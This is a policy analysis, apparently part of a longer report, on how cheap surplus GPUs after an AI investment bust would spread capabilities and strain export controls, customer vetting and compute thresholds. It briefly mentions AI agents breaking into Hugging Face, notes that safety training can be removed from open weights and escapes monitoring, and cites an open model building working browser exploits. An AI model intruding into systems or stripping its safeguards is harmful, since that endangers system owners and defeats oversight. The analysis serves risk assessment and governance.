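Budgets are a bigger difference. Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor's spending stays constant, then note that AI companies raised their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The largest companies accounted for most of the increase, which widened their lead, but a bust could reverse this.

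The table shows how many GPU-hours a leading developer could buy with a training budget of $1 billion, a smaller company with $50 million and a university group with $100,000.

| Buyer | At $2 an hour | At $1 an hour | At $1, with the leader's budget halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 500 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Smaller company | 25 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| University group | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

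If only the price of compute halves, the leader still has 20 times as much compute as the smaller company. If the leader's budget halves too, it can buy the same amount as before, which is now ten times as much as the smaller company has. Suppose that one dangerous capability takes 40 million GPU-hours of training and a more dangerous one takes 800 million. The smaller company can reach the first in either case, but the leader can reach the second only if it keeps its full budget. A bust could therefore spread existing capabilities while delaying new ones.

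The leader ends up with less compute only if its budget falls by a larger percentage than the price. If rents fell by 80 percent, to the floor, a leader that had lost half its budget could still rent two and a half times as much as before. Lower rents would take longer to have this effect on leading developers, because they own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts. The smaller company might also lose its investors. If the price and every budget fell by half, nobody would have more compute than before.

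### Smaller commercial developers

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, recommends answering its title question group by group, by listing the other ways each group could get the same capability. A cut in compute prices calls for the same analysis.

Smaller commercial developers are the group most clearly short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor". In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

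Lower rents would help such companies, but less than the table suggests. Training a near-frontier model takes a large cluster of tightly connected GPUs, which may stay expensive even when small groups of GPUs get cheaper. It also takes skilled engineers to keep thousands of GPUs working on one job. Chinese companies also face US export controls, which could block their access to some of the surplus at any price.

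Compute also explains less of the capability gap between AI developers than their spending suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, although it labels that figure speculative. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

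At the pace of the ImageNet example, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need about 21 months to catch up. Either training methods have improved much faster since then, or followers have advantages that the simple model leaves out, such as learning from published research or using distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

The final training run also costs less than the spending gap might suggest. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million H100-hours, or 2,000 GPUs for 12 weeks, and cost $11 million at $2.75 an hour. Halving the rent would save $5.5 million. That could bring a few newcomers into the field, though they would still have to pay for researchers, data and the experiments before the final run.

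### Open-weight developers and their lag

Pilz and colleagues at first assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. But when a developer releases a model's weights openly, everyone else can immediately use it without training their own, so a few developers' release decisions can matter more than what thousands of others pay for compute.

How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's general index combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes a separate cyber index from October.

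| What was measured | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested it in simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would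 have.

An open-weight model a few months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

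With a lag this short, the leaders' progress probably matters more than the price of renting compute. If the leaders stopped improving for a year, open-weight developers would have a good chance of catching up even at today's prices, and cheaper compute would help them do it sooner. But a company that gives its models away may struggle to raise money in a bust, and it could stop releasing new ones or start charging for them.

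On some biology tests, open-weight models score almost as well as leading closed models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological know-how relevant to weapons before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering such questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, but to the extent that this knowledge is dangerous, it has been free to download since 2025.

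### States

A large state can afford compute even in a boom, so a lower price changes little unless the state was short of money. China has trouble getting advanced chips at all. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If a bust idled GPUs in American data centers, Chinese developers could use them only as far as US rules and the owners allowed.

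States can also steal a model instead of training one. Pilz and colleagues list theft of a leading developer's weights as a separate way for capabilities to spread. A thief wouldn't have to pay for training but would still need GPUs to run the model. An intelligence agency probably already has enough to run one copy, and surplus chips would let it run many more.

The price matters more to a small or poor state, which could perhaps afford a second-hand cluster that was previously too expensive. But it would also need engineers, and for most purposes it could get a similar capability sooner by downloading an open-weight model.

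### Criminals and hobbyists

Most criminals have no reason to train a model from scratch. AISI calculated that, at developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run through its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the price of GLM-5.2 halved along with rents, an attacker would save $23 per run.

Modifying a small model is cheap too. Training Kane and colleagues' ten models cost $92 in total. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that someone with the weights can often undo this training easily. The developer of a closed model can also monitor use and ban customers, but nobody can do that for a model running on a private machine.

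Epoch gave a more realistic example than a simulated network in October 2026, when it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. At half that price, a criminal could develop twice as many on the same budget, so cheap compute could increase the number of attacks even if it doesn't make new kinds possible.

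Even with a working attack, a gang still has to choose victims, get past their defenses, collect the money and avoid arrest. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes between when a model becomes available, how long a particular group takes to adopt it, and what attacks follow. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in real cyberattacks, which is further evidence that the price of compute isn't stopping them.

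Hobbyists gain even less from lower rents in the short run, because they can wait for a good model that runs on a graphics card at home. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year. A hobbyist who means no harm could still publish a modified model that someone else misuses, and many can already afford to do that. At the Chinese rents given earlier, four hours on an RTX 5090 cost about $1.50.

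### How developers respond to cheaper compute

Developers who do gain from lower rents might become more careful or less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models them as competitors in a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

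Two equations describe what each developer gets for its compute:

*p = B × Xₚᵝ*

*s = A × Xₛᵅ × p⁻ᶿ*

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute the developer spends on performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety, respectively, grow with compute. The exponent θ determines how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

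If the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only when θ is greater than α/β. When θ is that large, a lower price makes a safe outcome less likely. To see why, suppose a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety odds change by a factor of

*2^(α − θβ)*

The extra safety compute improves the odds, but the extra performance makes the system harder to keep safe, and the second effect can outweigh the first. In Jensen and colleagues' example, α and β are both one half, so the dividing line is θ = 1. The table uses these values for two developers who each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, which gives an 81 percent chance that both avoid it. The table assumes that the developers double both kinds of spending, whereas in the full model they would also adjust the split.

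| θ | Change in each developer's safety odds | Chance that both avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 84% |
| 1 | × 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 78% |

In the last row, each developer spends twice as much compute on safety as before, yet the outcome is more dangerous. A company that announced a larger safety budget after a bust would not necessarily be safer.

Nobody has measured θ well for advanced AI. It could be low or even negative where customers buy only safe products, as they might with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scale similarly with a model's size. This is mildly encouraging, but the finding concerns early chatbots and is weak evidence about agents that can break into computer systems.

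The model also keeps the number of developers fixed, but a bust could change it. The access effect could bring in new developers. If each developer could independently cause a disaster and had a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, going from two developers to four would cut the overall chance of avoiding a disaster from 81 to 66 percent. A bust could instead bankrupt some competitors, which would raise that chance.

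The prize is fixed too, so the model's results depend on the price of compute relative to the value of winning. A bust would probably reduce both. If both fell by half, compute would be no cheaper relative to the prize, but the harm from a disaster would be larger relative to it, which should encourage care. Jensen and colleagues solved the race by computer for many combinations of values and did not prove their claims mathematically, so there could be exceptions even within the model.

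They also consider cheap compute that reaches only one developer, which could happen if one rich company bought up chips while its rivals lost their funding. A modest discount can make a safe outcome less likely, but a very large one lets the favored developer get so far ahead that it can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the developer wants performance only to win.

Even a discount for the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose two developers agree on how to build a safe system, but one fears a disaster more. If the more fearful one gets cheap compute, its rival may cut corners to keep up. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, helping the less fearful developer was safer. They note that this reasoning does not apply to someone who cares only about safety. Giving surplus GPUs to academic safety researchers, who are not in the race, would therefore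 avoid this particular risk.

### A debate about an AI crash

Remmelt (2025) argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that a crash would weaken AI companies and give campaigners a chance to restrict them. He wanted a broad movement outside the AI safety community to be ready for one. By his figures, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing over $5 billion a year. The post appeared in April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI risk.

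The commenter Vladimir_Nesov doubted that a crash would hurt AI companies so much. He wrote that they can cut spending on training and research at short notice, while the data centers built to serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. He thought the losses would fall mostly on cloud companies and the oversupply would make compute cheap, which "might be a wash for AI companies". He thought losing the support of the technology giants was a greater danger to them.

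Remmelt accepted much of this and estimated that compute makes up over half of AI companies' costs. If it were 60 percent and its price halved, a company could do the same work, but no more, with 30 percent less money. A company tied to long contracts at old prices would save less. Another commenter, Polar, described how progress could stall if slower model improvement led investors to withdraw and companies to cut costs, which would slow improvement further.

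Remmelt worried most about what researchers would do with the cheap GPUs. He expected that by then many would have concluded that enlarging today's kind of model was a dead end. With less pressure to release products, they would follow their own curiosity, and some might invent new architectures (basic designs for AI models) that need less compute and data.

In Pilz and colleagues' terms, a bust would then improve fₐ as well as fₕ. This is a serious concern because a better algorithm, once published, would make training cheaper for everyone, even after rents had recovered. Early tests of a new design can also be small, so researchers could run them on the scattered servers that a bust would leave cheapest.

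Part of the argument had become less convincing by late 2026. Remmelt expected a crash to follow the failure of existing methods, but those methods had kept producing stronger models, including the two whose cyber skills surprised AISI. Companies could still cause a bust by building or borrowing too much, but researchers would then have less reason to abandon those methods. Most new designs also fail, and a group that found a good one would need a large cluster to show that it worked at scale. The leading developers could copy it and run it on far more chips.

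### Cheap compute for defense

Defenders would pay the lower rents too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Even without a better model, a defender can run more copies, and surplus GPUs make that cheaper. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, $10,000 pays for about 217 simulated attacks on a company's own network, and at half the price it would pay for about 435. An attacker could afford the same number, but the defender can test openly, with full knowledge of the system and permission to fix it.

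When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

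The Firefox case supports Papadatos's argument. The browser's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, but users were still exposed because the updates hadn't reached them. More GPUs might have helped test the updates faster, but they would not have gotten users to install them. Cheap compute should help most where a defender controls its own software and can repair it the same day, as a large cloud company often can.

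Cheap compute would help much less against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very capable protein model, it may not be easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A possible treatment also has to go through laboratory work, trials and manufacturing before it protects anybody. The defenses they suggest include controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These depend on suppliers checking their customers and would work much the same whether GPUs were scarce or cheap.

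## Rules on who may rent or buy surplus chips

Companies that rent out or sell GPUs could check their customers, much as suppliers of synthetic DNA can. The number of dangerous users these checks would stop depends on where the chips go. For example, the new owner of a bankrupt neocloud's H100 can rent it out by the hour, sell it to another American company or sell it abroad, and different rules apply to each.

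### Renting in an American data center

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that compute providers check their customers roughly as banks do. Providers would keep records of large users, verify what they do and cut off those who break the rules. They could do most of this without reading a customer's code or data. A provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. Power use and network traffic can suggest whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

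The United States has few binding rules on who may rent chips in its data centers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. A provider may not serve anyone under US sanctions, but it appears to have no general duty to find out why a customer wants to use its chips.

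### Renting in a foreign data center

Foreign data centers have faced much stricter rules since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still taking comments. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that will give remote use of a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

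"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates for each chip and adds up:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

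A company supplying chips must get records of how the data center vets its customers, including who owns those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the data center must look beyond its direct customers. For example, a Singaporean startup that trains models for a Chinese company counts toward the threshold.

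The duty also applies to whoever holds the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Someone who bought a bankrupt data center in Malaysia would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

A determined customer could still do a lot below the threshold. Training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took about 4 million H100-hours by the earlier estimate, which a cluster just under the limit could supply in a little over seven months. An older rule covers some smaller sites by requiring a supplier to get a license if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's compute. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in a hall of 2,000 without triggering either rule. It could also rent from several unrelated data centers, since BIS combines only sites that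 are networked to share their work. Those scattered chips would suit many small jobs better than one large training run.

The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social network. The same GPUs can train language models, so the exemption depends on providers noticing a change in use. There also appears to be a gap for chips inside the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as applying to hardware that is going to a foreign country or changing use there, so the rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in the United States.

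Parts of the rule may not survive in court. BIS used to say that cloud companies were not exporting anything when they provided computing capacity. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the agency has authority for everything in the new rule. BIS now argues that renting chips to Chinese companies was often illegal already, under a 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the agency for presenting a new rule as one that had been there all along. Under BIS's argument, a buyer at a bankruptcy sale could discover that the failed company's past rentals were violations.

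### Selling within the United States

If the bankrupt neocloud's H100 goes to another company in Texas, neither side needs a license because the chip isn't being exported. Sellers may not knowingly help a smuggler, but they don't have to report an ordinary domestic sale. A foreign investor that takes over an American data-center business may face a national security review, but one that buys a truckload of servers through an American broker probably won't.

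Buying second-hand servers within the country is the easiest route for a university, which could purchase them like any other equipment. It is also an easy first step for a smuggler, because although the next buyer needs a license to send the chips abroad, no one is required to track the chips and check whether that buyer applies for one.

### Selling abroad

Whether a foreign sale needs a license depends on the buyer's location and ownership, and sometimes on where the chip ships from. The table shows how the rules apply to a used H200, which faces slightly looser rules on China than newer chips do. It draws on legal summaries from Katten, National Law Review, The Legal 500 (*‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026) and Baker McKenzie (*BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

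| Buyer | License needed? | How BIS reviews it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European data center with ordinary customers | No | – | Katten |
| Buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless it has a US headquarters or parent | Case by case | National Law Review |
| Most buyers in the United Arab Emirates | Yes | Presumes approval | The Legal 500 |
| Buyer in China, chip shipped from the US | Yes | Case by case, under strict conditions | Baker McKenzie |
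| Buyer in China, chip shipped from another country | Yes | Presumes denial | Baker McKenzie |

A Chinese company cannot avoid these rules by buying through a subsidiary in Europe. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report that guidance from May requires a license wherever the subsidiary is located if its ultimate parent is in China.

The seller or shipper has to check the buyer, but it may know little about what happens after delivery. Shipping Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China requires a US license. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carries a Bloomberg report of 27 November 2026, describes Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center linked to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that a company at the data center had pledged a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell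 GPUs, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan.

The evidence for that rack is good, though Bloomberg's reporters do not describe seeing it. They found its serial number in the lender's filings and entered it in a public warranty database, which identified it as a model made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. The evidence for other hardware at the site is weaker. Another company listed a Blackwell server and 32 H200 servers in its loan documents, but gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers. It had also received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labeled "storage chassis" at $264,108 each, a plausible price for a GPU server but far too much for a chassis.

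Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached Shanghai, and Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Bloomberg also had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent chips to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The report is strong evidence that some chips got past the restrictions, but weak evidence of how many. Local media describe a site designed for up to 800,000 servers, and the filings cover only a tiny fraction of that.

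Chinese lenders will accept restricted GPUs as collateral. If a borrower defaults, the lender can sell the chips to someone else in China, and BIS is unlikely to learn who has them.

Nvidia and the US government both screened Megaspeed poorly. Nvidia gave the company a sought-after endorsement within four days of its founding. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 but put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, only on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added nobody to that list since October 2025. A similar two-year delay after a bust could let a buyer of cheap chips do a lot of business before being blacklisted.

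### Whether the rules have created a surplus in Asia

The price cuts of November 2026 came just as the new rule took effect. CafeF partly blames US limits on shipments to certain countries for the spare capacity in Asia, but gives no figures or source.

Restricting shipments should reduce the supply of chips in those countries and raise rents, but losing Chinese tenants could leave data centers half empty. Some tenants may have left early, but the rule gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a license, until about 17 February 2027. So any surplus the rule causes should be clearer in the spring than it was in November.

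Everlyn and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds, far more than the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering. A license requirement could therefore have a large effect, but BIS will review applications case by case and may grant many of them.

If the tenants do leave, the data centers will still have chips, power and staff but fewer customers, and safety researchers could rent the spare capacity remotely. The rules would then have given them cheap compute by excluding other customers, which is close to what this kind of policy is supposed to do.

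### Duties that begin with a large training run

Other laws regulate developers according to how much compute they use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

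Both laws place these duties on the developer. If a developer ignores them, it can still rent a cluster, and the cloud company doesn't have to tell a regulator. The record-keeping that Heim and colleagues propose would help close this gap.

The table shows the cost of reaching each threshold at the mid-September H100 rent and at the floor of about 55 cents, again assuming that a training run achieves 40 percent of an H100's maximum speed.

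| Threshold | H100-hours | At $2.75 an hour | At $0.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS remote-access limit, 750 H100s for 30 days | 540,000 | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | 6.9 million | $19 million | $3.8 million |
| California SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $191 million | $38 million |

A company with $50 million to spend on training could exceed California's threshold at the floor price but not at September's price. Cheaper compute would therefore bring more developers under these laws, which is useful if they comply, but many would be newcomers without a compliance department. California also reserves its most extensive requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a newcomer could train a very large model and face far fewer requirements than OpenAI does.

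Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and its developer will no longer meet California's threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more developers of harmless models.

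Small jobs fall far below all of these limits. Kane and colleagues' ten models took 33 H100-hours in total, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about 1/200,000 of the European threshold.

### Why a bust would strain the rules

In a shortage, a data center loses little by turning away a suspicious customer because others are waiting for the chips, but after a bust there may be no other customer. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has 1,000 idle H100s, and a customer with unclear ownership offers $1.20 an hour per chip, against running costs of 55 cents. Refusing would cost the neocloud $5.7 million a year, possibly enough to decide whether it survives. The staff who should ask who owns the customer might also be among the first it lays off.

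Lenders could strengthen or weaken compliance with export controls. Katten advises them to check that borrowers comply and to treat violations as a form of default, which gives a solvent neocloud a strong reason to obey. After a default, though, the lender becomes the seller and wants the highest price it can get for chips that lose value every month.

Each resale adds another chance for a mistake. If a different bad buyer tries to buy the chips at each of four sales, and each seller catches bad buyers 95 percent of the time, all four will be caught only 81 percent of the time. Records also get worse with resale. A manufacturer may know who first bought a server but not who bought it from a liquidator three years later.

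Smuggling could also become more profitable. If rents collapsed in the United States while China remained short of good chips, the price gap between the two markets would widen. The gap would be smaller if the bust hit Chinese AI companies just as hard.

A glut would make legal chip exports to China easier by helping exporters meet one of the conditions for an H200 license. They must certify that the United States has enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie. They would still need testing in the United States and safeguards against improper remote access.

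In the five Asian and South American countries, the rule could instead determine who wins at auction. A local university needs a license to buy a bankrupt local owner's H100s, while an American hyperscaler doesn't, as long as the seller reports the sale. The university needs one because the rule covers transfers within those countries as well as imports. If H100 rents fall by 34 percent a year, as they did from 2023 to 2025, a three-month wait for the license costs creditors about a tenth of the chips' value. They would then have good reason to sell to the hyperscaler even if the university offered slightly more.

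The license requirement is hard to reconcile with other American aims. Egan wanted Washington to supply friendly countries with compute just below the frontier, and named Brazil as a country to draw closer. Surplus H100s would suit that plan well, but Brazilian buyers have needed a license for them since November.

### Checking where the chips are

A location check would help with resale because it tracks the chip instead of relying on each seller's paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and a signal from the chip.

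In one version of the signal, the chip answers a message from a server whose location is known. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. The chip must also use a secret key stored inside it to answer, or another computer could reply in its place.

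The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this or put it in writing. It already sells a fleet-management tool that can show customers which country their chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that signals were the cheapest option.

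In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the bill. The agreement included the AI Overwatch Act, which would give lawmakers more control over exports of advanced chips (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

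Even if the location requirement becomes law, it may take effect too late for a bust in 2027. The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose it, as Rehman, a critic without legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can move the chips back for the day.

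The act would cover chips that are exported or transferred within a foreign country. A smuggler who bought H100s at a Texas auction would be unlikely to add a tracking system before hiding them in a shipment, so domestic chips would need one too. Tracking would show where a stolen or smuggled chip was but would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a license before going online. That would stop smuggled chips from working, but it could also stop a university's second-hand server if the manufacturer ended support for it.

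### Conditions on bankruptcy sales

A bankruptcy court already has to approve the sale of a failed company's main assets, so it is a convenient place to vet chip buyers. The court could require bidders to name their ultimate owners, say where they will install the chips and pass the same duties on to the next buyer. Under American bankruptcy law, a court may similarly have to appoint an ombudsman before a company sells customer records in breach of its privacy policy.

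Creditors would object to any condition that excluded the highest bidder. A court would also struggle to monitor chips for years after the sale, so the records would need to go to BIS. The conditions make most sense for whole clusters, because the paperwork for a single used server could cost more than the extra safety is worth. An owner could also avoid the conditions by selling privately before filing for bankruptcy.

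Congress could also give a public buyer the right of first refusal, meaning the right to take a cluster by matching the best private offer. If the top bid were $12 million, a national laboratory could buy the cluster for that price. That would reduce the risk of a hidden bailout in a public cloud purchase. But bidders may not bother to inspect a site if the government can match their bid and take the cluster. If that lowered the best bid to $10 million, creditors would lose $2 million, and lenders who expected such losses would charge neoclouds more from the start.

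Even priority rights over Chinese buyers have been hard to pass. The GAIN AI Act would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could offer them to China, but Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove it from the 2025 defense bill. A priority right for national laboratories would also take chips from American companies, so it would probably meet more opposition.

### Vetted access and the burden on small groups

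The most common objection to customer checks is that large companies can afford them but small academic groups can't. If vetting a new customer costs a provider $500 in time, that is trivial for a company renting 10,000 GPUs but more than five times the $92 in GPU rent for Kane and colleagues' ten models. A provider might stop accepting small customers, as some neoclouds did during the shortage. Researchers who study dangerous behavior would have another problem, because training a deliberately flawed model can look suspicious to someone who doesn't know the reason.

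Setting the threshold high enough solves most of the cost problem. The largest experiment in the earlier comparison used 96 H100s, about an eighth of the BIS limit. The whole CAIS cluster of 256 A100s is about a tenth of the limit, because each A100 has less than a third of an H100's processing performance. A threshold at that level could therefore exempt nearly all academic safety projects from checks, including those of a Chinese university renting one server in Singapore.

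Groups that need more computing capacity could apply for vetted access. CAIS and the NAIRR pilot already review applications, so a researcher could use one approval with several providers. The reviewers should understand safety research well enough to tell a useful experiment from a dangerous one. They would also need to admit people outside well-known universities, or the scheme would repeat the unequal access to existing public machines.

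Exempting small rentals from customer checks would let some criminals rent chips unchecked. A graduate student studying a flawed model and a criminal removing a model's safeguards may both need one GPU for an afternoon, so no compute threshold can distinguish them. Checking everyone's identity would deter some criminals, but others would use stolen accounts or a graphics card at home. Customer checks work much better for large clusters, because there are few renters, each pays enough to justify an investigation, and a training run lasts long enough for someone to notice it.
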